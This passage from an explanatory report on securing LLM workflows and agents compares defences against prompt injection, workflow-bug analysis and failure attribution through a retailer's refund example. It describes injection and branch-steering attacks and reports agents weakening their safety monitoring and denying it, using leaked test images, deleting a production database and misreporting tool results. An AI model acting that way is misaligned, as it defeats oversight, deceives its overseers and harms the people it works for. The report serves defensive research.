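5. Before each tool call, policies written as Python functions check the tool, its inputs and their tags, and either allow or block the call.

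A malicious message in the channel can't add a step to this plan, but it can make the quarantined model return a thief's address instead of Bob's. The tag shows that the address came from the channel, so a policy against untrusted recipients would block the outgoing message, even if the address really was Bob's.

This helps explain why CaMeL is secure but often fails to complete tasks. The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in areas such as banking and travel, plus versions that contain injected instructions. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing defence, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the harmless tasks. The competing system completed 59 and failed to stop four attacks. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test, which may have reduced the number of tasks it completed.

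With GPT-4o, CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on the policies halves CaMeL's success rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that the system trusts the user's request, which is its most important limitation for the retailer. If the retailer gave the planner a customer's e-mail as the request, a thief could dictate the plan. The request therefore has to be the retailer's own instruction, with the e-mail supplied as untrusted data. Because that instruction is the same for every refund, a developer can write the plan once and add the tags and policies to it, instead of having a model write a new plan each time.

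### Leaks, and checks before the plan runs

Several groups extended CaMeL or repaired weaknesses in it in 2026. Garby and colleagues describe two kinds of leak that its tags can miss. The first can occur when a program skips a branch that depends on a secret. CaMeL marks a variable as secret if such a branch changes it. If the program skips the branch, the variable keeps its public tag, even though its unchanged value may reveal whether, say, an account balance is above a threshold. The second leak comes from the code that retries failed plans, which the tags don't cover. Each retry can reveal one more bit of a secret through whether a policy blocked the attempt.

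One alternative is a small programming language in which every value carries a tag and every operation passes it on. A proof in Lean shows that tagged data can't influence protected results unless the program explicitly permits it, though whether a program finishes can still leak information. An agent written in this language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies turned off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

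Nikolaou and colleagues check a plan before any tool runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, turns the plan into a diagram of every state the program can reach, then tests rules against every path. One rule concerns payments:

```
AG( call_send_money  ⇒  ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted) )
```

AG means "in every state, on every path", and a value is tainted if it depends on an untrusted source. The rule forbids any plan in which outside text could determine who receives money or how much. The retailer's workflow would fail this check because the amount, 900 euros, came from the complaint. When a plan fails, CaMeLoT gives the planner the path that broke the rule so that the planner can write a better plan. The check can reject safe plans because it makes overly pessimistic assumptions about how loops run.

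### When one protected agent calls another

A system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without policies. A user asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The first agent read the applicants' details from a database, the second wrote the summary, and the third sent it. The database contained a planted instruction to e-mail the details to an outside address.

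The first two agents followed their plans exactly. But the second put the summary into its instruction to the third, which treated the whole instruction as a trusted request. The third agent then planned two messages, one to Julie and one to the outsider. The retailer's extraction step has the same weakness because it makes a customer's claim look like the company's own data.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that if agents can freely pass tool results to one another, any such hierarchy with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data has some request for which that data can change an agent's plan.

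Their repair, multi-CaMeL, splits the input of each call between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of variables, which it can use only by name. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The results are only weak evidence about attackers who adapt, because the set of attacks was fixed and none of them worked on GPT-5.5 even without a defence.

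The drop in success rate seems to shrink as models improve. On another benchmark, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two.

### Steering a plan down an approved branch

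A fixed plan is harder to write for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because what will appear there can't be fully predicted. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare a branch for each likely situation, such as a cookie banner. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four in AgentDojo. This approach kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

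Attackers can also exploit those branches. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, and the agent followed its approved plan for dismissing banners and clicked through to the attacker's site. The researchers call this branch steering because the attacker adds no step and only influences which prepared branch runs. Someone could do the same to the retailer by wording an e-mail like a fault report to avoid the fraud check.

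*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that branch steering attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against a plain dual-model agent and 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent. The paper's defence, COBRA, limits which sites and tools each branch can use and which values it can send. It sets these limits before the agent reads anything untrusted, and code checks every outgoing request against them. If no trusted source supplies an important value, COBRA prompts the user for it.

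COBRA stopped every attack in the paper's benchmark and completed 97% as many harmless tasks as the plain dual-model agent. The perfect score is partly due to the paper's definition of success, which counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action broke the limits in force. Limits that are too generous would still let harm through. The retailer should therefore give each branch its own limits. If technical support can send out replacement kettles, it needs an ownership check and a cap on value, just as the refund branch does.

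### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- A: it processes untrusted inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a job requires all three properties, a person or another reliable check should supervise the agent. Meta's example is an assistant that manages an inbox. A spam message could instruct it to forward private e-mails to a thief. Removing any one of the properties prevents this. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work without access to real private data, or need a person's approval before writing to anyone new.

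Meta warns that following the rule isn't sufficient and that less serious harm remains possible. For example, an agent with no private data can still be tricked into posting spam if it reads untrusted pages and can write to a public site. A diagram reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) contradicts this warning by labeling every pair of properties "Safe".

Human approval is also a weak fallback, and it works best when the system rarely asks for it. Meta concedes that people may confirm a warning without reading it, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worry that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

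A more basic problem for workflows is that the rule applies to a session, which Meta equates with one context window. In a prompt chain, each model call starts with a fresh context. The retailer's extraction call has property A, the deciding call reads company data and so has B, and the payment code has C. No single step breaks the rule, yet the thief receives 900 euros. Developers should therefore apply the rule to the whole path a piece of text can take. Meta's explanation supports this reading, since it describes the aim as preventing an attack from completing the path from A through B to C.

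### Redesigning the refund system

The retailer can apply these ideas without CaMeL. One call without tools reads the e-mail and returns only an eight-digit order number and one of five reasons. Code does the rest:

```
claim = model("Return the order number and the reason.", email)
if not (claim.order is 8 digits and
        claim.reason in [broken, wrong, missing, late, unwanted]):
    send_to_person(email) and stop

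order = find_order(claim.order)
if order is missing or order.customer != sender
   or order.refunded or order.item_count > 1:
    send_to_person(email) and stop

amount = refund_table(order, claim.reason)           # plain code, no model
if amount > 100 or refunds_this_year(sender) >= 2:
    send_to_person(email) and stop
pay(order.original_payment_method, amount)
```

This design removes the call that decided the payment, along with the complaint field. When the thief writes that a supervisor has approved 900 euros, the output has no field for that claim. The code pays at most 40 euros, the price in the order record. The fraud and tone checks can still run before payment because they can only block it.

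The protection comes from the code that checks the output, because injected text might make the model ignore its prompt. Constrained decoding, in which software prevents a model from generating anything outside a set format, would serve the same purpose. A free-text field such as "other remarks" would undo the protection as soon as a later model read it.

An attacker can still supply false values, such as by saying that a working kettle is broken or giving whichever reason leads to the largest refund. Someone with three past orders has 15 possible combinations of order and reason. The refund for each is no more than the order's price, and the annual limit caps the total at 200 euros per customer. Prompt injection gains the attacker almost nothing here, since an ordinary lie would produce the same output. Protection against lies has to come from the fraud check, or from a rule that the customer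 must send the kettle back.

The ownership check depends on the retailer knowing who sent the e-mail. Sender addresses are easy to forge, so the retailer should have customers log in to confirm a claim. Paying only to the original payment method limits the damage further, because a forged request would then send the money to the real customer.

The new design is also less helpful. Staff now have to handle orders with several items, which prevents the mistaken refund for the second kettle but takes time. They also have to handle any case that doesn't fit the five reasons. If a customer writes that a kettle gives off sparks, the output is just "broken", and the warning is lost. A separate call could answer yes or no to whether the e-mail describes a danger, and alert staff if it does. An outsider could use that call to trigger false alarms but not payments.

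The reply needs the same treatment. If the model that writes it receives only the order, the reason and the outcome, it can't repeat injected text to the customer's own AI assistant. But it also can't answer anything else the customer asked.

### Which of these designs companies use

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which let a coding agent carry out jobs such as sorting bug reports, separate reading from acting. *Under the hood* (GitHub, 2026) explains that the agent can read the project but can't change it directly and can only add proposed changes to a queue. After the agent stops, code checks whether the developer allowed that type of change, enforces limits such as three proposed code changes per run, and removes secrets and unwanted links. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* requires write permission to be kept in a separate environment from the model, with only structured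 data passing between them.

GitHub (2026) moved the product to public preview in June and quotes the car retailer Carvana as a user. In July, InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reported that the security company Noma Security had made one such workflow reveal private data. That workflow read issues written by outsiders, had access to private projects and could post public comments, so it had all three of Meta's properties. Queuing the comment for a check didn't help, because the workflow was allowed to post comments and the secret was in the comment's text.

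Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes FIDES, a defence that tracks where data comes from. It became an experimental feature of the company's Agent Framework in May. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and checks the labels before a sensitive tool runs. By default, it also hides untrusted text from the main model and sends it to a quarantined one. If a developer forgets to label a source, FIDES treats it as trusted and public, which is a risky default. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes similar experimental support in GitHub's command-line coding assistant, though this support doesn't yet cover all tools.

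There is less evidence for CaMeL itself. The security company Sophos wrote, apparently before FIDES was released, that no production-grade version existed. ConductorOne, a software company, says its own design separates privileged agents from quarantined ones, but it doesn't show how widely it uses them.

The principle has spread further than the full designs. OpenAI's August 2026 guide, *Agent security in the enterprise*, tells companies to prevent untrusted text from authorising consequential actions by itself. In its example, an agent that processes invoices finds that a software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and amount are permitted, but nobody asked the agent to sign a contract. OpenAI recommends letting routine invoices through and requiring separate approval for any new commitment.

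## What unsafe actions come from the wiring itself, and how are they found?

The redesigned refund system can still lose money even if nobody attacks it and the model makes no mistakes. Suppose a customer whose kettle arrived broken accidentally sends the same e-mail twice. Two runs of the workflow start within a second of each other. Both extract the right order number, look up the order and see that it hasn't been refunded, so both pay 40 euros. The order record was accurate when each run read it, but one run's payment made the other run's check out of date. To prevent this, the retailer needs a payment service that refuses a second refund for the same order.

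Testing each step separately wouldn't reveal this fault. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed. Chen and colleagues studied faults in how developers connect the steps, which they call workflow bugs. They collected 861 reports from the issue trackers of 13 open-source frameworks and classified 783 as workflow bugs, excluding problems with configuration or model quality. They counted a report only if the fault was visible in the workflow's graph and disappeared from it after the repair. An inspection could therefore find all 783 bugs in principle, but the count is weak evidence of how often workflows fail for other reasons.

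### Six kinds of workflow bug

Chen and colleagues derived six categories from 31 of the reports.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | A step never runs, or a loop never ends | A developer adds a step but forgets to connect it, and the framework accepts the workflow anyway |
| Broken data handoffs | A step's output doesn't fit the next step | A jailbreak check sends its verdict in a form that no later step accepts |
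| Misrouted dispatch | A route leads nowhere, or two exclusive routes both run | A router names "researcher_tool_node", but the step is called "researcher_tools" |
| Corrupted shared state | Steps overwrite each other's data or read it too early | Parallel workers write to one slot, and the last result erases the others |
| Unwired subflows | A nested workflow lacks an input it needs | The main workflow never connects the nested one's request input, so later steps can't run |
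| Role and interrupt violations | A step has tools it shouldn't have, or an approval comes at the wrong moment | A manager that should only decide whose turn it is also has its own tools |

Misrouted dispatch doesn't include the e-mail about the sparking kettle, because that router chose a branch that existed and worked.

About a quarter of the bugs are visible from the workflow diagram alone, such as an arrow to a missing step. The rest depend on how the steps and slots behave. For example, when two parallel steps write to the same slot, the slot's merging rule determines whether both writes are kept, and the diagram doesn't show that rule.

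NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit, a library for building agents, contained an example without such a rule. The example split a batch among parallel steps that each wrote a summary to the same slot. When two steps finished in the same round, one summary silently erased the other, or the framework stopped with an error. Small batches worked, so a quick test would have passed. If the retailer's three checks shared a slot like this, the tone check's "yes" could erase the fraud check's "no", and the aggregator would pay.

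In another project, two parallel branches were each connected separately to the same step, instead of through a join that waits for both, so the step ran twice. If the branches were checks and the step made a payment, it could pay twice, and the first payment could go out before the slower check had finished.

### The $47,000 loop

Chen and colleagues' main example is a research workflow in which one step analyses, the next verifies, and the verifier always sends the work back. Each step is valid, and the framework accepts the graph. They report that a single run cost $47,000 in model calls, when proper limits should have kept it under $50.

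Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, describes four agents with no limit on steps or spending. Two of them kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days, and the team noticed only when the monthly invoice arrived. The details are uncertain because Anhaia is retelling a Medium post, and the article's weekly costs cover four weeks and total only about $25,700. These agents also chose to keep messaging each other, whereas the loop Chen and colleagues present is fixed in code. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build a Production Safe Agent Loop* describes another loop that cost between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents that includes runaway loops and unlimited retries.

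Anhaia recommends a cap on the number of steps, a dollar budget, and a detector that stops the run when a tool receives the same input twice. The cap and the budget work regardless of what the models write. The detector is less dependable because it compares exact text, so it misses an agent that slightly rewords its question. It can also stop a legitimate retry.

The retailer's normal refund takes fewer than ten model calls, so the code could enforce limits like these before each call:

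```
if calls_so_far >= 20 or cost_so_far + max_cost_of_next_call > 0.50:
    send_to_person(email) and stop
```

A limit can have wiring faults of its own. In one project that Chen and colleagues examined, the workflow could never reach the check that counted steps. In another, a failure counter kept returning to zero, so it never reached its cap. The code also has to do something safe when the limit is reached. A third project returned its final revision without passing it to the reviewer, a mistake the retailer could easily make in the loop that improves its replies:

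```
repeat at most 3 times:
    if evaluator_accepts(draft):
        send(draft) and stop
    draft = revise(draft)
send(draft)                        # nobody has checked this version
```

The last line should send the draft to a person instead.

### Permissions and approvals

Limits on the number of steps don't help when a single action does the damage. Chen and colleagues cite a case in which an agent in the coding tool Cursor tried to fix a configuration error and deleted a company's production database and every backup within seconds. Its credential allowed much more than the job required, and nobody had to confirm the deletion. The company recovered the data from an internal snapshot that the agent didn't know about.

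Each step should therefore have only the access its job requires. At the retailer, the extraction call and the tone check need no tools. The fraud check needs to read past orders but not change them. Only the payment code needs the payment credential, and the payment provider should restrict that credential to refunds of at most 100 euros to the original payment method. A bug in the workflow's checks then can't release 900 euros, because the provider enforces the limit separately.

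Larger refunds need a person's approval, and the system must request it after the order, amount and recipient are final but before making the payment. Chen and colleagues found workflows that requested confirmation before any agent had produced something to confirm. If the retailer requested approval before calculating the amount, an employee might agree to refund a broken kettle without knowing that the system was about to pay 900 euros.

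The approval also has to stay attached to that payment. In one of the projects, several runs shared the slot that recorded which run was waiting for approval, so an approval could resume the wrong one. An employee at the retailer could approve 40 euros for one customer and release 900 euros to another. To prevent this, the code can store the order number, amount and recipient with each approval, compare them with the payment details just before paying, and ask for a new approval if anything has changed.

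A step that receives only its own sub-task can't check the purpose of the whole task, because sub-tasks that are each harmless can do harm in combination. The employee therefore needs to see the e-mail, the order and the proposed payment on one screen.

### Checking a workflow before it runs

Chen and colleagues built an analyser, APSIS, that looks for workflow bugs without running the workflow or calling a model. It reads the structure that the framework builds from the developer's code and turns it into a graph with labels for how each step and slot behaves. It then compares the graph with 12 bug patterns. In plain words, the pattern for a lost parallel write is:

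```
report slot c if:
    c keeps only the latest value, and
    two different steps, u and v, both write to c, and
    no path leads from u to v or from v to u
```

The last condition tests whether the two steps could run at the same time. As published, it also fits two branches of a router, even though only one of them runs for each e-mail, so it could cause a false alarm. To find endless loops, APSIS looks for groups of steps that can all reach one another and checks whether each group has an exit that works in that framework.

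Researchers have checked business processes in a similar way since the 1990s. A standard requirement, called soundness, is that every case can finish, that it finishes properly, and that every task can be reached. The designer of a business process normally fixes the possible next steps and the condition for leaving a loop. In a model workflow, a model can output the name of the next step, and a loop may end only when a model decides that the work is done, and APSIS has patterns for both situations.

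Chen and colleagues tested APSIS on 135 faulty workflows from six frameworks and on the repaired version of each. It took a median of 0.7 seconds per workflow, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The table compares it with other methods.

| Method | Faulty workflows flagged | Repaired workflows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The frameworks' own checks | 0% | 0% |
| CodeQL, a general code analyser | 7% | 3% |
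| CodeQL, adapted to read workflow graphs | 17% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 88% | 67% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

The frameworks' score of zero is probably partly due to how the bugs were collected, since developers seldom report a mistake that the framework has already pointed out. The language models found about as many faulty workflows as APSIS but also flagged about half or more of the repaired ones. Their prompt asked for a separate verdict on each of the six categories, which gave them six chances to raise a false alarm. When the models also had to name the right category, they found only 39% to 44% of the bugs. Without the behaviour labels, APSIS found only half of the bugs.

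Half of the workflows in the test were faulty. If only 50 of a company's 1,000 workflows had a bug, about 36% of the alarms would be correct. The alarms would still be useful because each one identifies the step or connection to inspect.

APSIS also found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 open-source projects. The maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. About half involved corrupted shared state, and several were in the frameworks' own examples, which developers copy into live products. The list includes only bugs that maintainers accepted, so it doesn't show how many alarms they rejected.

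### What the analyser misses

APSIS checks how steps connect and can't tell whether a model's output is true, so it would miss the false approval in the 900-euro e-mail. It would also miss the refund for the second kettle, because "2 kettles" is a valid value for the item field. It probably wouldn't find the double refund either, since each run by itself checks and pays in the right order. Its main patterns for permissions and approvals check whether a coordinator has tools and whether approvals come in a sensible order, but they don't measure how much a credential allows.

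The 84% also applies only to bugs that show in the graph. The patterns came from the same collection of reports as the test cases, so unfamiliar kinds of bug could be harder to find. The retailer would also have to build its workflow in one of the six supported frameworks or write a program that translates its code into APSIS's format.

### Tracing a failure back to its step

If a workflow has already done something wrong, the developer has to find the step responsible. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *AgentEval*, do this with a graph of the finished run that shows which steps used which outputs. Their method works in three stages:

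1. A language model scores each step from 1 to 5, judging most steps by the input they received.
2. If a step scores below a threshold, and a step that fed it did too, AgentEval treats the failure as inherited. It blames the lowest-scoring of the steps that fed it.
3. If none of the steps that fed it scored below the threshold, AgentEval marks the failing step as a root cause.

For the second kettle, the extraction step should score badly because it omitted that only one kettle was broken. The deciding call should score well because its decision followed from the details it received. AgentEval would trace the error to the extraction step, as long as the judging model detected the omission.

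Guo and colleagues tested the method on workflows for customer service, data analysis and document processing. In 150 runs, human experts identified 195 failing steps. AgentEval found 89% of them, while the same judge found 67% without the graph. Judging only the final output found 41%, though this can't flag an earlier step unless the final output visibly fails. Across all 450 test runs, 63% of failing steps inherited their failure from an earlier step.

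AgentEval identified the right root cause 72% of the time, compared with 38% without the graph. Human experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. When AgentEval was wrong, it usually pointed to a step next to the real cause. Its rule attributes a failure to an earlier failing step even if the later step made a separate mistake. The largest group of errors came from runs where several independent failures converged at one step.

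Engineers also used AgentEval for four months during development. It traced 23% of the customer-service failures to a bug that cut off part of the retrieved policy text, and fixing that bug lowered the failure rate by eight percentage points. The median time to find a cause reportedly fell from 4.2 hours to 22 minutes, but the first figure comes from a survey and the second from system logs. Guo and colleagues count 23 regressions (changes that made a workflow worse) caught before release, but the teams judged only eight of these to be genuine, 12 to be borderline and three to be false alarms.

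### The MAST list of failure types

AgentEval's failure categories draw on MAST, a list of 14 failure types from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Human experts developed the list from 150 recorded runs, and a language model then used it to label 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems. The table gives each type's share of the labelled failures. The shares for the last two groups come from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which reproduces the list.

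| Group | Failure types |
|---|---|
| System design, 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognizing that the task is finished (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying an assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents, 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.8%) |
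| Verification, 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Most of these runs used GPT-4o or other models from 2025 or earlier, so current systems probably have a different mix of failures. Some types of failure also depend on the design. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations require a shared process, so they don't occur when each agent has its own context. In a fixed workflow, a model can't restart the process or repeat a step unless the developer built a loop, but it can still check work incorrectly or leave out information.

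Cemri and colleagues also show that changing the wiring can improve results without a better model. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say contributed to a 9.4% increase in task success.

A failure type can be common without causing runs to fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, note that Cemri and colleagues often found verification failures in successful runs too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading the record of a finished run can't separate what caused a failure from what happened alongside it.

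### How well automatic methods find the faulty step

Researchers usually test automatic attribution by giving a model the record of a failed run and asking which step was decisive. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that the best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%.

Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same benchmark. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of short runs, which averaged nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of long runs, which averaged 29. The percentages imply that the test had only 28 long runs, so the best and worst models differed by four runs in that group.

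Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the short runs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. They conclude that models contain more information about the failure than their answers show. But only the classifiers had been trained on labelled failures, which may explain part of the gap.

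Better records also make it easier to find the step that caused a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs with the full input and output of every step. Their main method found the right step 30% of the time with full records, compared with 17% without the inputs and the description of the system. Rerunning parts of the system to test possible explanations raised the figure to 33%. This is a reason for the retailer to save the exact context of every model call, because the output of the deciding call doesn't show what the extraction step left out.

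The right answer also depends on how a benchmark assigns blame. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* assigns it to a later step if that step misses an error it was meant to catch. Suppose the retailer adds a final check before payment, and the check lets the second kettle through. The benchmark's rule would assign the blame to the check, while AgentEval's would usually assign it to the extraction step. The retailer should probably repair both.

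High scores on artificial failures may not carry over to real ones. The benchmark *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a successful run up to some point and then inserts an error, so the researchers know where the failure began. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on the wording of each step. It found 91% of these inserted errors but only 27% of natural failures from the 220-run collection. It still found 87% of the inserted errors when the content words were masked, so it may have learned to recognize the form of an artificial error. On frameworks left out of its training, it was right 49% of the time, no better than always blaming the last step.

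A shortlist may be more useful than a single answer. On another set of 126 natural failures, Duan and colleagues' method ranked the right step first 37% of the time and among the top three 78% of the time. These runs averaged only about nine steps, and three steps picked at random included the right one 35% of the time.

### Rerunning the failure

Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend testing a suspected cause by restoring the system to a saved point, changing only the suspected part of the history, and letting the run continue. The test requires a faithful copy of the system, which is harder to make than it seems. In their experiment, tools failed at random. The saved copies passed a check that they were identical to the original state, but the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

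The copies omitted the system's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. The restored runs all agreed with one another, so comparing them only with each other would have hidden the problem. Saving the position removed every difference. The final outcomes were the same throughout, and no language model was involved, so it is unclear how often such differences would lead a developer to blame the wrong step.

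*CARE* (2026) describes a more practical version for customer-service agents. Where possible, it reruns a failure while changing the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time, and it leaves the cause labeled "unknown" if it can't isolate it. This avoids retraining a model to work around a broken tool.

The retailer can do much the same with the second kettle, using saved inputs and a payment service in test mode. It could add "only one of the two is broken" to the extracted details and run the deciding call ten times. If the call now approves one kettle nearly every time, but still approves two with the original details, the missing information caused the mistake and the retailer should change the extraction step.

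## Is a fixed workflow safer than an agent that chooses its own steps?

The retailer can rerun its deciding call separately because every refund passes through that call at the same point. An agent with the same tools might look up the policy and past orders in a different order for each e-mail, or pay a refund without looking up anything. Code that fixes the order of steps prevents payment without those lookups, whatever the model outputs. But the model can still make wrong decisions, and the system has few options for handling an unexpected e-mail.

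### What a fixed path makes possible

A developer can list everything a fixed workflow might do. In the redesigned refund system, every claim ends in one of two ways: code pays at most 100 euros to the original payment method, or a person receives the e-mail. Suppose an agent could instead use five tools in any order for up to ten steps. The number of possible sequences would be:

```
5 + 5² + 5³ + ... + 5¹⁰ = 12,207,030
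```

That doesn't count the different inputs each tool accepts. Most of these sequences would be harmless or pointless, but nobody could test them all. With the fixed system, the developer can test every branch, and a reviewer can read the code once and approve it for all later e-mails.

Permissions are also easier to set in a fixed workflow, because each step can have only the access it needs. An agent needs access to every tool its job might require, unless the surrounding code changes its permissions as it runs.

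*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) objects that a web agent reads untrusted text immediately before choosing its next action, so injected text can add actions that nobody planned. If a program fixes the actions beforehand, injected text can mostly change only values, such as a refund amount, which code can check against a set limit.

An agent that chooses its own steps can cause harm without an attacker. In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News. OpenAI said the cause could be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. A workflow whose steps can't reach the monitoring settings can't weaken them, however its models interpret an instruction. An agent without that access can't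 either, but it is harder to decide what access to withhold when nobody knows which steps the agent will take.

*WildRoadBench* (2026) contains a simpler example. It tests agents on building systems that detect road damage in aerial photographs. One agent couldn't find suitable public training data, so it searched nearby folders and used an exposed copy of the test images. The researchers disqualified the agent. A fixed workflow with no step for searching folders would have stopped for lack of data.

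### What a fixed path can't handle

Suppose a customer writes again to say that the order number in the first e-mail was wrong. The retailer's workflow treats this as a new message, and the router may well label it "question". An agent could connect the two e-mails and correct the claim. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) favors an agent because real conversations include corrected inputs and decisions that the system has to revise. It adds that people without technical training find an agent's written instructions easier to change than a program.

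An unexpected e-mail usually just makes more work for the retailer's staff, because the code sends anything it can't handle to a person. Without that fallback, the code could send an unusual message down the closest matching branch, even if the match is poor.

Recovery is a more difficult trade-off. If the order database is down, the workflow stops, while an agent might find the same order in the shipping records and carry on, which could save a whole day's refunds. But an agent that can find a way around a broken database may also find a way around a deliberate restriction. The agent in the road-damage test was also trying to overcome an obstacle.

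People can also trust a fixed workflow more than they should. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) notes that a workflow can pass every check and still violate the policy as a whole. One type of violation it describes involves sums. For example, if the retailer's policy requires a person to approve refunds above 100 euros, a customer with two 90-euro orders could still receive 180 euros without approval. Each refund is within the limit, so only a check on the total would stop the second one.

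A reviewer can know that the policy check always runs before payment without knowing whether the check received the right information, as the false approval for 900 euros showed.

### A form, a query and an agent

Direct comparisons have mostly measured accuracy. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) tested three ways of using a model to answer questions about a program's source code, such as where a user's input can reach a database. All three used Joern, an analysis tool whose query language is rare in models' training data.

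In the direct design, the model wrote the query itself. In the constrained design, it filled in a form with fields such as the type of analysis and the start and end points, and ordinary code turned the form into a query. The agent could take up to ten steps, choosing among five analysis tools, before writing an answer. The table shows how often the result was correct.

| Model | Model writes the query | Model fills in a form | Agent with tools |
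|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0% | 55.0% | Excluded for technical failures |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7% | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% |

With Qwen 72B, the agent used about eight times as many tokens on average as the constrained design, and 8 of its 60 runs reached the step limit without an answer. Sometimes a tool returned the right result and the agent misreported it. The constrained design also solved, at least once, every task that the agent solved. The small models benefited less from the form because they often filled it in incorrectly.

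However, Narasimhan had already done much of the difficult work for the constrained design by writing the code behind the form by hand, and that code covered every task in the test. The scoring was also harder on the agent, because its written answer had to match the output of a query. Accepting partial matches raised the agent's score from 25% to 35%.

The evidence covers only 20 tasks and small or mid-sized models from 2024. Narasimhan limits the conclusion to fields with a formal structure and accepts that planning is valuable when nobody knows the right steps beforehand.

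### Nineteen tasks

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared the two more broadly, across 19 tasks in areas such as finance, medicine and planning. Fixed workflows scored 0.64 on average and agents 0.56, using the same model (DeepSeek-V3.1) and tools. The workflows cost $0.70 per 100 tasks and the agents $1.66. The agents' tool calls often failed because the model wrote them incorrectly.

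The workflows scored higher on 12 tasks and the agents on seven. The largest gap was on questions about financial reports, where the workflow scored 0.75 and the agent 0.32. The agent did slightly better in simulated customer service for a shop, the task closest to the retailer's, scoring 0.56 against 0.52, but it cost about 50% more.

The researchers refined the workflows by hand over about six weeks but gave the agents a default prompt. Part of the difference therefore comes from the developers' knowledge of each task. Putting that knowledge into code is a good reason to build a workflow, but an agent with equally careful instructions might have narrowed the gap.

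Giving a system more freedom can also be worth the extra money. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), a fixed pipeline for visual puzzles cost $0.25 per task, while an orchestrator cost $0.62 and scored nearly ten percentage points higher.

### Agentless and its successors

In 2024, software repair provided one of the best-known arguments for fixed workflows. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, built a system that repaired bugs in three stages:

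1. It narrowed the search from the whole project to suspicious files, then to classes and functions, and finally to the places to edit.
2. It generated several possible repairs.
3. It generated tests that reproduced the bug, ran them together with the project's existing tests, and used the results to choose a repair.

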